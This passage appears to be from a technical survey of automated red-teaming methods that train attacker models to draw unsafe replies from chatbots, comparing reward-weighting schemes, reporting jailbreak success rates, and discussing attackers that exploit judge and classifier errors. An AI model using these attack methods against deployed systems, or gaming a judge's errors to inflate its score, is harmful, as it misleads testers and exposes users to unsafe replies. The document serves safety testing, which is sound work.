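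The program then divides the weights by their total. At the start, diversity, toxicity and readability each get a third. With λ at 10 and the readability weight still at 1, toxicity gets 83%. DiveR-CT is therefore maximising an ordinary weighted sum at any moment.

DiveR-CT adapts its weights to its results, whereas EQL draws them at random throughout. But DiveR-CT's network does not take the weights as input, so a tester who wants a different balance has to set a new target and train again.

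In DiveR-CT, the weight λ never quite settles, because it rises when toxicity drifts below the target and falls again when toxicity recovers. Zhao and colleagues think these swings help, because each dip gives the attacker a chance to leave a stale topic and look for a new one. The swings can also produce mixtures of attacks that no fixed weight singles out. Suppose one style of attack scores 0.9 on toxicity and a more varied style scores 0.5. A fixed weight would favour one of the two, but a weight that keeps crossing the point where both earn the same total reward could produce half of each and average 0.7. This works only because the tester keeps the prompts from the whole run rather than just the final attacker.

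#### Comparison with tuned fixed weights

The main baseline was the curiosity-driven attacker of Hong and colleagues, which sums toxicity and novelty rewards using fixed weights. Zhao and colleagues tuned its toxicity weight to match DiveR-CT's success rates, so the comparison includes a small weight sweep. Each method had three training runs of 512,000 prompts. The target was a small chatbot based on GPT-2. Higher diversity scores are better.

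| Attacker | Success | Diversity of wording | Diversity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity reward only | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity, weight 1 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| DiveR-CT, target 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.128 |

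DiveR-CT was more diverse at every level of success, though the difference in diversity of wording is small in the lower rows. Its success rates were also close to the targets. The curiosity attacker's weight controlled the success rate much less reliably. After a change to the novelty reward, a weight of 0.4 gave a success rate of 48% instead of 69%.

The two methods also differ in their novelty reward. The curiosity attacker compares each new prompt with all earlier ones. Once the history contains 100,000 prompts, repeating one of them hardly changes the average, so the attacker can keep earning novelty reward for the same unusual prompt. DiveR-CT compares a prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours, so after 16 repeats the prompt is compared only with copies of itself.

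Zhao and colleagues tested the two changes separately. With the old comparison against the whole history, DiveR-CT scored 0.117 for diversity of meaning at a success rate of 69%, compared with 0.084 for the curiosity attacker and 0.123 for the full method. The constraints therefore account for most of that gain, although this version was no better than the curiosity attacker on the measure of wording in the table. This is the best evidence so far that changing the weights during training can beat a tuned fixed weight on a language model. Zhao and colleagues did not test random weights, so it isn't clear whether the weights have to respond to results or whether any change would work.

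Like other attackers trained against a classifier, DiveR-CT can exploit the classifier's errors. It did so less than the other attackers tested, as a second classifier confirmed, because it stops seeking higher toxicity once the score is high enough. But in the published examples against Llama 3, the classifier gave a puzzled reply about breakfast food a 63% chance of being toxic. Errors like this count towards the target as much as real failures do.

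A bank could use the same form for several safety criteria. It could ask for the most diverse attacks that cause a leak in at least 20% of replies and bad advice in at least 30%. Because each constraint applies to an average over replies, the bank would need a separate target for replies that fail in both ways. The targets also have to be achievable. If the chatbot never leaks anything, the weight on privacy will rise to its cap and stay there, and the attacker will spend most of its effort trying to cause leaks.

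### A gate instead of a weight

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, also start from constraints but don't adjust any weights. One model invents an attack strategy, and a second applies it to a particular harmful request. The strategy has to differ from earlier ones, and the rewritten request has to keep its original meaning. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty before anyone scores the target's reply. If both succeed, only the harm score counts:

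reward = *R* if every constraint holds, and a penalty otherwise

A very harmful reply therefore can't make up for a repeated strategy, as it could in a weighted sum. *R* is 0, 1 or 2. The attacker earns one point if its prompt works on a deliberately weakened copy of the target and a second if it also works on the target itself. The first point gives the attacker something to learn from when the real target almost never fails.

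On harmful requests held out of training, the 100 best strategies succeeded 56.4% of the time against Vicuna 7B, compared with 32.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same constrained problem. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, the figures were 13.5% and 0.5%. The strategies were also less similar to one another. The two methods differ in both the gate and the weakened copy, so it's unclear from this comparison how much the gate contributed. The weakened copy seems likely to matter most on a target as resistant as Llama 2.

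The same gate could require a leak before the attacker earns anything for bad advice, which would reward only joint failures. An untrained attacker would then earn almost nothing, so it might help to start training against a weakened copy of the chatbot.

### RedTopic and its reward vector

*RedTopic* is the closest published relative of EQL in red-teaming. Its attacker, a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, receives an everyday sentence and turns it into a prompt meant to draw a harmful reply. The reward vector has four entries:

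**R** = (closeness to the original model, exploration of new tokens, combined score, readability)

The goals that conflict most are not separate entries. The combined score already merges toxicity with topic diversity, using the harmonic mean:

*H*(*a*, *b*) = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Like the product in Beutel and colleagues' reward, this favours balanced prompts. The program then combines the result in the same way with a score for relevance to the original sentence, and lowers the combined score if the wording is too repetitive.

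RedTopic's training method extends PPO to vector rewards. Its critic predicts a separate total for each reward in the vector and learns from a shifting mixture of vector and utility losses, as in EQL. Each training iteration uses a randomly drawn weight vector, but in the published formulas neither the attacker nor the critic takes the weights as an input, and there is no search over other weights. RedTopic therefore produces a single attacker trained for an average of the weights, and a tester cannot steer it by changing them.

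The random weights also hardly vary. A single random number between 1.2 and 2 sets all four. It scales the weights on the combined score and on readability equally, so their ratio is always three to one. The combined score's share of the total weight ranges only from 71% to 73%, whereas an EQL-style search would cover 0% to 100%.

#### Against a plain sum

One of RedTopic's tests replaces the vector method with ordinary PPO on a weighted sum of the same four rewards. The target was GPT-4o.

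| Training method | Success | Topic diversity (× 100) | Topic yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 21.4% ± 15.9 | 15.9 ± 3.8 | 3.22 |
| Reward vector | 23.6% ± 7.7 | 13.6 ± 1.8 | 3.23 |

Topic yield is the total diversity score of the successful attacks per 100 attempts. The two methods have practically equal topic yields, and the difference in their average success is small compared with the spread. The vector method was about twice as consistent between runs. That helps a tester who can do only one run, but it doesn't show that the vector method finds failures a weighted sum would miss.

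Scaling could explain the greater consistency. The vector method rescales each reward separately before adding them, so that all four vary by a similar amount. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that in GRPO, a plain sum favours whichever reward varies most. If leak scores range from 0 to 1 and advice scores only from 0.45 to 0.55, an attacker trained on the sum will mostly learn to raise the leak score, even with equal weights. In the RedTopic comparison, the weights for the sum were set to balance the rewards' average contributions, but fixed weights can't correct for changes in the rewards' spread during training. A designer could rescale the rewards without adopting anything else from EQL.

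In another test, however, the program trained on all the scores as separate entries, without any harmonic means, and the diversity scores overshadowed toxicity and readability. Different weights might have corrected this. Still, the system handles the main conflict with a non-linear formula applied to each prompt, and ordinary PPO can use that formula just as well.

How RedTopic compares with other attackers depends heavily on the measure. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 24% of attempts, while DiveR-CT succeeded in 80%. RedTopic had a higher topic yield than DiveR-CT, 3.23 to 1.35, but DiveR-CT led by 38.5 to 12.2 on a similar measure of how much the sentences differed in meaning. Adding the same topic score to DiveR-CT raised its topic yield to 2.31, so about half of RedTopic's lead in topic yield came from rewarding topics.

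The topic score may be the most useful part of RedTopic for a tester with several criteria. It measures distance inside Llama Guard, a classifier trained to recognise different kinds of harm, so an attacker can raise it by moving from fraud to privacy, for example. RedTopic spread its attacks more evenly over twelve hazard categories than the other attackers that choose their own topics, and it did so without a weight for each category.

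### Jailbreak-Zero and its trade-offs

Jailbreak-Zero, which appeared in 2025 and at the ACL conference in July 2026, has "Pareto optimal" in its title, but it uses no reward weights at all. Hu and colleagues measure four things:

- **Success** is the share of prompts that draw an unsafe reply in all five attempts.
- **Coverage** is the share of 14 safety policies for which success exceeds 10%.
- **Diversity** is the number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts, averaged over the policies.
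- **Fidelity** is how closely the prompts resemble those of real users, judged by a small language model trained on such prompts.

Hu and colleagues obtained different trade-offs by changing the training data. The attacker, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, first generates thousands of prompts per policy. It is then trained on pairs of prompts through direct preference optimisation, which makes the better prompt in each pair more likely without a separate reward. To increase diversity, they start with more pairs and remove near-duplicates until 2,000 pairs per policy remain. To increase fidelity, they add pairs in which both prompts work but one sounds more like a real user.

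The table shows the results against Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data | Policies covered | Success | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| 2,000 random pairs | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| 2,000 varied pairs, chosen from 3,000 | 13 | 54.9% | 216 | 0.441 |
| 2,000 varied pairs, chosen from 5,000 | 12 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Random pairs plus 1,000 for fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
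| Varied pairs (from 5,000) plus 1,000 for fidelity | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

The last version beats the untrained attacker on every measure, and none of the five trained versions dominates another. The five therefore form a Pareto front among the settings tried, but better settings may exist. Compared with random pairs, choosing from 5,000 pairs nearly doubled the number of topics, yet lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points.

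The main comparisons include no attacker trained on a weighted sum of these goals. They compare Jailbreak-Zero with rival methods only on attack success. Jailbreak-Zero broke GPT-4o on 99.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, with up to 30 prompts per request. The study therefore can't show whether training attackers with a range of weights would have reached the same trade-offs.

The theory of weighted sums would also be hard to apply to this front, because diversity is not an average over single tests. Taking half the prompts from one attacker and half from another might cover more topics than either attacker does alone, so the usual argument about mixtures and dents in the front doesn't apply to diversity.

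One control does work after training, like EQL's weight input. While the attacker writes, the program can blend its token probabilities with those of a model of real users:

(1 − α) × attacker + α × user model

With the untrained attacker, raising α from 0 to 0.2 increased fidelity from 0.475 to 0.498, but success fell from 21.1% to 12.6%. A similar blend of a privacy attacker and an advice attacker would be easy to try. However, blending the words of two good attacks may not produce a good attack, and EQL has the advantage of learning a separate policy for each balance between the goals.

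Coverage treats the safety policies separately, which makes this study more relevant to a bank than its other goals suggest. Hu and colleagues also trained the attacker on only the nine policies it could already break. Success rose two- to fourfold on other policies too, including four where it had been below 10%, though training on more than 3,000 pairs per policy reduced this benefit. Experience with one criterion can therefore help with another, and EQL relies on a similar effect when it shares one network between all weights. But each prompt targets a single policy, and none of the measures counts replies that violate two.

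### Changing weights when training models to behave well

Developers who train chatbots also have to balance several rewards. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly, briefly and clearly. They tested two rules that adjust the reward weights in response to training progress.

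The first rule is for developers who already know their preferred weights. It keeps those weights but multiplies the whole reward by

0.5 + 1.5 tanh(Δ*HV*)

Δ*HV* is the hypervolume that the latest version of the model adds to the front found so far. The multiplier is 0.5 if the version adds nothing and about 0.65 if it adds 0.1. The multiplier changes how strongly the model learns, but not the relative weights of the goals. Standard GRPO divides the rewards by their spread, which cancels a multiplier that is the same for every answer in the batch, so the rule should have had no effect on the GRPO runs. Their accuracy did differ from that of the fixed-weight runs (0.850 against 0.832 in one setting and 0.825 against 0.832 in another), but variation between runs could explain that.

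The second rule does change the weights:

*w*ᵢ ← *w*ᵢ × exp(*k* **g**ᵢ · (**g**₁ + … + **g**ₙ)), then rescale so that the weights sum to one

The gradient **g**ᵢ is the direction of change in the model's parameters that improves goal *i*, and *k* sets the speed. A goal gains weight if the model can still improve a lot on it and if improving on it also helps with the other goals.

With GRPO and the Qwen3 8B model, this rule gave an accuracy of 0.836, compared with 0.830 to 0.836 for the three fixed weight vectors. Its answers were slightly clearer and much shorter, at 650 tokens compared with 831 to 861. With REINFORCE, a simpler training algorithm, the rule beat all three fixed vectors on every goal. With a third algorithm, its answers were shorter and clearer than those from the fixed vectors, but slightly less accurate than those from the best one. The rule needed about six fewer training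 steps, out of roughly 70, to reach its best results. In a separate programming test, both rules gave better trade-offs between correctness and security than fixed weights did.

Lu and colleagues argue that changing weights can reach parts of the front that fixed weights miss. Their results fit a simpler explanation equally well: the rule shifts training effort away from a goal once the model has learned it. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, lower than in any of the fixed settings, yet the answers were the shortest. A run with the weights fixed at their final values would help separate the two explanations, but the main comparisons don't include one.

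The second rule could easily make an attacker more likely to repeat one trick. Suppose success has a gradient of 2 in some direction and novelty has a gradient of 1 in the opposite direction. They add up to 1 in the direction of success, so the exponent is 2*k* for success and −*k* for novelty. With *k* = 0.1, equal weights become 0.57 for success and 0.43 for novelty after one step. After ten such steps, success has 95% of the weight. A rule like DiveR-CT's would instead move weight back to novelty once success passed its target.

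Lu and colleagues report limited gains on two models where shorter answers made accuracy worse. Real conflict between goals is therefore a known weakness of their method, and red-teamers normally face such conflict. They also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because deriving the second rule requires the rewards to combine linearly. That penalty often keeps an attacker's prompts from turning into gibberish. A red-teamer also wants to find many different failures, whereas a developer wants one model that does well on everything.

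### One safety criterion against another

Work on separate safety criteria is harder to find. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) comes close in how it defines the problem. Each exchange gets a vector of scores between 0 and 1, one per threat category, and the aim is to find a limited set of prompts that together expose the most risk across the categories. One prompt could expose leaks and another bad advice, so even an optimal set might not contain a prompt that causes failures in several categories at once.

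*ARES* (2026) looks for inputs on which a language model fails and so does the reward model that is supposed to correct it during training. Its attacker combines topics, personas, goals and tactics, and adapts its strategy to the weaknesses it finds. The joint failures it looks for involve two components rather than two criteria. The safety experiments in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) look for diverse failures but guide the search with a single score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), which cannot distinguish a leak from bad advice.

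*RACC* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to detect which safety concepts a prompt touches, then calculates how many concepts, and how many combinations of them, a set of tests covers. A tester could use it to compare the prompts found by EQL with those from a weight sweep. The tester would still need to count joint failures, because a prompt can touch on both privacy and financial advice without making the chatbot fail at either.

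None of these systems trains an attacker to trade off one safety criterion against another under different weights. The large attackers of 2026 instead receive their goal in words. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained on many environments with different goals. Wallace and colleagues mixed in ordinary training tasks so that it would remain good at following instructions. The attacker in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* also became better at pursuing goals that were not in its training. Early attempts with a single goal and a simple detector had produced cruder attacks and more exploitation of the detector than training on many goals with varied judges.

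Stating the goal in words can partly replace EQL's weight input, because it also lets a tester train one network for many goals and choose among them afterwards. Words are less precise than weights, since a tester can't ask for exactly 70% privacy and 30% advice and expect to get it. But a tester can ask directly for a leak and bad advice in the same reply. Training on such combined goals, with a judge that checks for both violations, would be a strong alternative to EQL for finding joint failures.

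## When safety criteria are neither fixed nor independent

EQL allows the criteria to be related in any way, but its convergence proof assumes that the reward function stays the same throughout training. Treating each criterion as a separate goal, as MORLOT did in the driving tests, instead assumes that a search can pursue one goal without regard to the others. Both assumptions often fail in chatbot testing, which also depends on judges, whose mistakes an attacker can learn to exploit.

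### When weights matter

Suppose an attacker targeting the bank's chatbot can learn three strategies. The table gives invented scores for privacy and advice, in that order, in three situations.

| Strategy | The two judges nearly agree | The privacy score never moves | The criteria conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | (0.80, 0.79) | (0.02, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.10) |
| G | (0.60, 0.61) | (0.02, 0.60) | (0.55, 0.55) |
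| H | (0.30, 0.31) | (0.02, 0.30) | (0.10, 0.80) |

If the judges nearly agree, F dominates the other two and the Pareto front is a single point, so F is the target for EQL, a weight sweep and a single run with any weights. If the chatbot never leaks anything, F is also best under any weights that count advice at all, so the task effectively has one objective. In driving tests by Wu and colleagues, fixed weights did better than EQL in such cases.

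The weights matter only when the criteria conflict. When they do, F is best if the weight on privacy is above 0.64, H is best if it is below 0.36, and G is best in between.

A tester can check for conflict before using EQL. The easiest way is to calculate the correlation between the judges' scores on replies already collected, which takes no new calls to the target. But the correlation describes only those replies, not what a trained attacker could achieve. The scores may be uncorrelated in the sample even though some undiscovered strategy scores 0.9 with both judges.

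A better check is to train one attacker per criterion and score each on the other criteria too. If the privacy attacker elicits almost as much bad advice as the advice attacker, the weights will hardly matter. The Commonwealth Bank's attacker makes 2,400 attempts per run, so at that rate the check would take 4,800 attempts for two criteria and 24,000 for ten.

The correlation also determines how common joint failures are. If each of two violations occurs in a share *p* of replies and their correlation is ρ, the joint failure rate is

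*J* = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two criteria are each violated with probability *p* = 0.1, both are violated 1% of the time when the violations are unrelated, about 6% when their correlation is 0.55, and less than 1% when it is negative. The conflicts between criteria that make weights useful therefore also tend to make joint failures rare, so a tester who wants joint failures may gain little from EQL's range of weights.

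Separate goals cause other problems. If two criteria are nearly the same, two attackers will find the same failures. If the search drops a criterion after its first violation, as MORLOT does, it may stop looking for bad advice before it finds a reply that combines bad advice with a leak.

### What the measured correlations show

Different kinds of harm seldom occur in the same reply. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) labelled questions and answers with 19 categories of harm. Economic crime and white-collar crime had a correlation of 0.55, but most other pairs had low or negative correlations. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), which presents a multilingual safety benchmark, severe hate and physical violence overlapped most, partly because severe hate is defined to include violence against protected groups. Most other categories were largely separate.

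Language-model judges can make criteria look far more alike than they are. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models judge answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. If a red-teamer's judge gave similarly correlated scores, the reward vector would contain roughly the same number several times, and EQL would have nothing to trade off even if the failures themselves were quite different. The problem may be smaller for something as concrete as a leaked account number, since four of the five criteria in the study concern quality rather than harm.

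The usual remedy is to ask the judge about one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this to avoid halo effects, in which a judge's impression of one quality affects its ratings of the others. With ten criteria, this takes ten judge calls per reply instead of one. Separate scoring also may not be enough. When Feuer and colleagues tried it, the raw scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models did not.

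A criterion's name is also a poor guide to what a judge measures. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used five benchmarks to rank 13 open models by how often they gave unsafe replies in each harm category. The table shows the average rank correlations for three of the ten categories.

| Category | With the same category on other benchmarks | With other categories on the same benchmark |
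|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

A model's privacy ranking on one benchmark therefore predicts its ranking for other harms on that benchmark better than it predicts its privacy ranking on other benchmarks. These correlations are calculated across models rather than replies, so they don't show how often a single reply violates two criteria. But they suggest that a bank could get a different Pareto front just by switching to another privacy judge.

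### ARES and failures that occur together

Amazon's ARES searches for requests that both the target model and the reward model used to train it fail on. On these requests, training may reinforce the unsafe behaviour instead of correcting it.

A helper model writes each harmful request, along with a harmful reply and a safe one. A judge scores the target's own reply from 0 (a full refusal) to 5, and the program sorts the failures into three types:

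- **Type A:** the reward model gives a harmful reply a high score, but the target does not produce one itself.
- **Type B:** the target gives a harmful reply, and the reward model correctly gives it a low score.
- **Type C:** the target gives a harmful reply, and the reward model gives it a high score.

*ARES* is inconsistent about which reply the reward model scores. It is the helper's prepared reply in one passage and the target's own reply in others. Only scoring the target's own reply can show that the target and the reward model both failed on the same text.

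The search found a failure in 63.5% of attempts, but the paper does not report how many were of each type, so readers can't tell whether the two components fail together more often than they would by chance. If the 63.5% includes all three types, and the components failed equally often and independently, each would fail in about 40% of attempts and both in about 16%. A much higher share of type C would show that the failures are linked. Anyone who reports a joint failure rate should therefore also report the two single rates, which takes no extra work.

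After a success, the program makes the ingredients of that request (its topic, persona, goal and tactic) more likely to be used again. It multiplies each one's sampling weight by

1 + 0.2 × (*h* / 5) + 0.2 × min(*m* / 40, 1)

Here *h* is the judge's harm score and *m* is the reward model's score. Without the cap on the sampling weight, the most harmful reply possible adds 20%, a completely fooled reward model adds 20%, and both together add 40%. The rule is therefore an equally weighted sum that rewards a joint failure no more than two separate ones, even though type C is the main concern. A joint-event reward would fix this easily because the program already has both scores, but it would give little guidance at first.

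The repair gives better evidence that the two components should be treated together. ARES first retrains the reward model on failures of types A and C, then uses it to retrain the target on requests behind types B and C. This raised the share of safe replies on HarmBench from 75% to 95%. Retraining only the target, with 3,000 successful attacks, reached 86%. The full repair used a larger dataset, but that can't explain the whole difference, because it had already reached 91% with 2,000 examples. The search and repair took about 13 hours on eight A100 processors, including nine hours for the search. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 7% to 10%.

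### When rewards change during the search

When rerun on the repaired system, the same search found failures in only 4.3% of attempts. An attacker still relying on its records from the first round would have badly outdated information about the target.

EQL can handle a change in the bank's priorities because only the weight vector changes. It has trouble when the scores themselves change or the target starts to reply differently.

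Yang and colleagues prove that each round of updates brings any two sets of estimates closer together. They apply the same update to both sets and subtract one result from the other. The immediate reward is the same in both results, so it cancels, leaving the difference between the next-state estimates multiplied by the discount factor γ. The proof requires both updates to use the same rewards and next-state probabilities.

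That still works within a single round, but the final step of the proof fails because it repeats one update T indefinitely and shows that the estimates approach one ideal, **Q\***. If the rewards change, the update changes each round, and so does the ideal that the estimates approach. The proof for updates in small batches also fails, because it assumes sets of estimates that shrink around a single ideal.

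If the changes are slow, the damage is limited. Suppose the weighted reward for any action changes by at most δ per round. The ideal then moves by at most δ/(1 − γ) per round, and the long-run error is at most

δ / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, a drift of 0.01 per round can leave an error of 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted total is 10, so an error of 1 may be tolerable. But the bound assumes that every update uses current rewards, while EQL also learns from stored moves whose rewards may be thousands of tests old.

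| Change | What is no longer fixed | What the stored moves get wrong | Remedy and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The archive of found attacks grows | The novelty reward | The novelty score | Recalculate it, with no new calls to the target or judge |
| Developers retrain the target | The rewards and the target's replies | The scores and the next states | Repeat the conversations, at the full cost of new tests |
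| The operator rewrites a safety policy | The reward for that criterion | Its scores, and sometimes where a conversation ended | Judge the saved replies again, with one judge call each |

Adding the archive to the state would make the novelty reward a fixed function again, but then almost no state would occur twice, much as in MORLOT's table of Q-values. Recalculating the stored scores is more practical, but it corrects only the scores of past moves, so the attacker may still overestimate the novelty of future ones.

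Retraining the target damages stored data the most. Rescoring an old reply is pointless if the target would no longer give it. In a conversation, the attacker's later messages may not make sense either, since they respond to things the retrained target might never write. In the ARES case, if the two rounds used similar requests, at most about 7% of the failures from the first round would have remained after the repair.

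A repair aimed at one criterion can affect another, so it isn't safe to keep using the privacy records even though the developers retrained the chatbot only on advice. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harassment alone lowered the share of harmful replies to chemical and biological requests from 98% to between 32% and 44%.

A rewritten policy is easier to deal with, as long as the tester has saved the text of the replies and not just their scores, because the replies can then be judged again. But if a conversation ended because of something that no longer counts as a violation, a new judgement can't show what the chatbot would have said next. If the new policy adds a criterion, EQL's network also needs more outputs and a longer weight vector.

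These changes weaken EQL's main advantage over a sweep, its ability to reuse each test under many weights. PPO and GRPO learn mostly from recent attempts, so they have fewer old records to correct. But if the chatbot is repaired halfway through a sweep, the earlier and later runs test different versions of it. When comparing methods, it is best to freeze the target, the policies and the judges until every method has finished, although the results may then describe a chatbot that is no longer in use.

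### When the score rises but nothing has gone wrong

Even if everything stays fixed, the attacker may learn to exploit the judge's errors. Khan and Hadfield-Menell scored the same replies with judges from several benchmarks. One judge rated 97% of them unsafe and another 12%, because the first counted almost any answer as a violation, while the second required specific harmful details. An attacker trained on the first would learn to get an answer, but not necessarily a harmful one.

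The bank's advice criterion is especially hard to judge. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) compared six judges on replies about regulated matters such as finance and on replies about overt harms such as violence. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The table gives the English results, with raw agreement in brackets.

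| Question | Regulated advice | Overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply safe? | −0.04 (74%) | 0.60 (92%) |
| Does it contain warnings? | 0.13 (82%) | 0.52 (81%) |

The judges agreed about the safety of advice no more than chance would predict. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, and the others mostly disagreed. The low figure for warnings is a problem for the bank, because the AILuminate standard counts financial advice as a violation only if it lacks a disclaimer.

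Safety verdicts also depend on wording. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues reworded the advice without changing its substance, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts on the different versions agreed only 78% of the time. An attacker could exploit this by getting the chatbot to phrase harmless advice in a way that the judge labels unsafe.

Training against a model may also make its replies harder to judge. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports that two judges agreed on 66% of replies to attacks optimised against a different safeguard, compared with 78% to 93% in the other samples. The difference is less clear after correcting for chance agreement.

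Shared errors are particularly harmful when the tester rewards joint failures. Suppose the privacy judge and the advice judge each wrongly flag 5% of harmless replies. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 25 of 10,000 harmless replies. If one model makes both judgements and its errors always coincide, that number rises to 500. The reward would then train the attacker to produce more of these false joint failures.

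The main remedy is a held-out judge, which scores the attacks at the end but plays no part in training. It should probably come from a different model family, because *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. This takes only one extra call for each attack the tester reports. *ARES* includes a check of this kind on 100 replies, in which a second judge agreed with at least 97% of the labels and three human researchers with at least 96%. However, that check counted anything short of a full refusal as unsafe, which is much easier to judge than whether financial advice needs a disclaimer.

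Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right. In one scenario in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), two general-purpose models agreed closely with each other (0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement), but neither agreed much with a specialised safety classifier (0.24 and 0.28). The general-purpose models may be right, or they may share a mistake.

Adding judges does not necessarily help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with human raters on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, while the best single judge had 0.75. Agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97, so judges with good overall agreement can still handle a particular criterion badly.

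It would make sense for the bank to have people label a few hundred replies on each criterion before training starts. If they can't agree on what counts as bad advice, the bank needs to rewrite the definition before it chooses between EQL and a weighted sum. People should also read a sample of the joint failures at the end, including those from the baseline. This is slow and expensive, but it can catch errors that all the judges share. The held-out scores must not be used during development, because a tester who repeatedly picks the attacker with the best held-out score will gradually select for the held-out judge's mistakes too.
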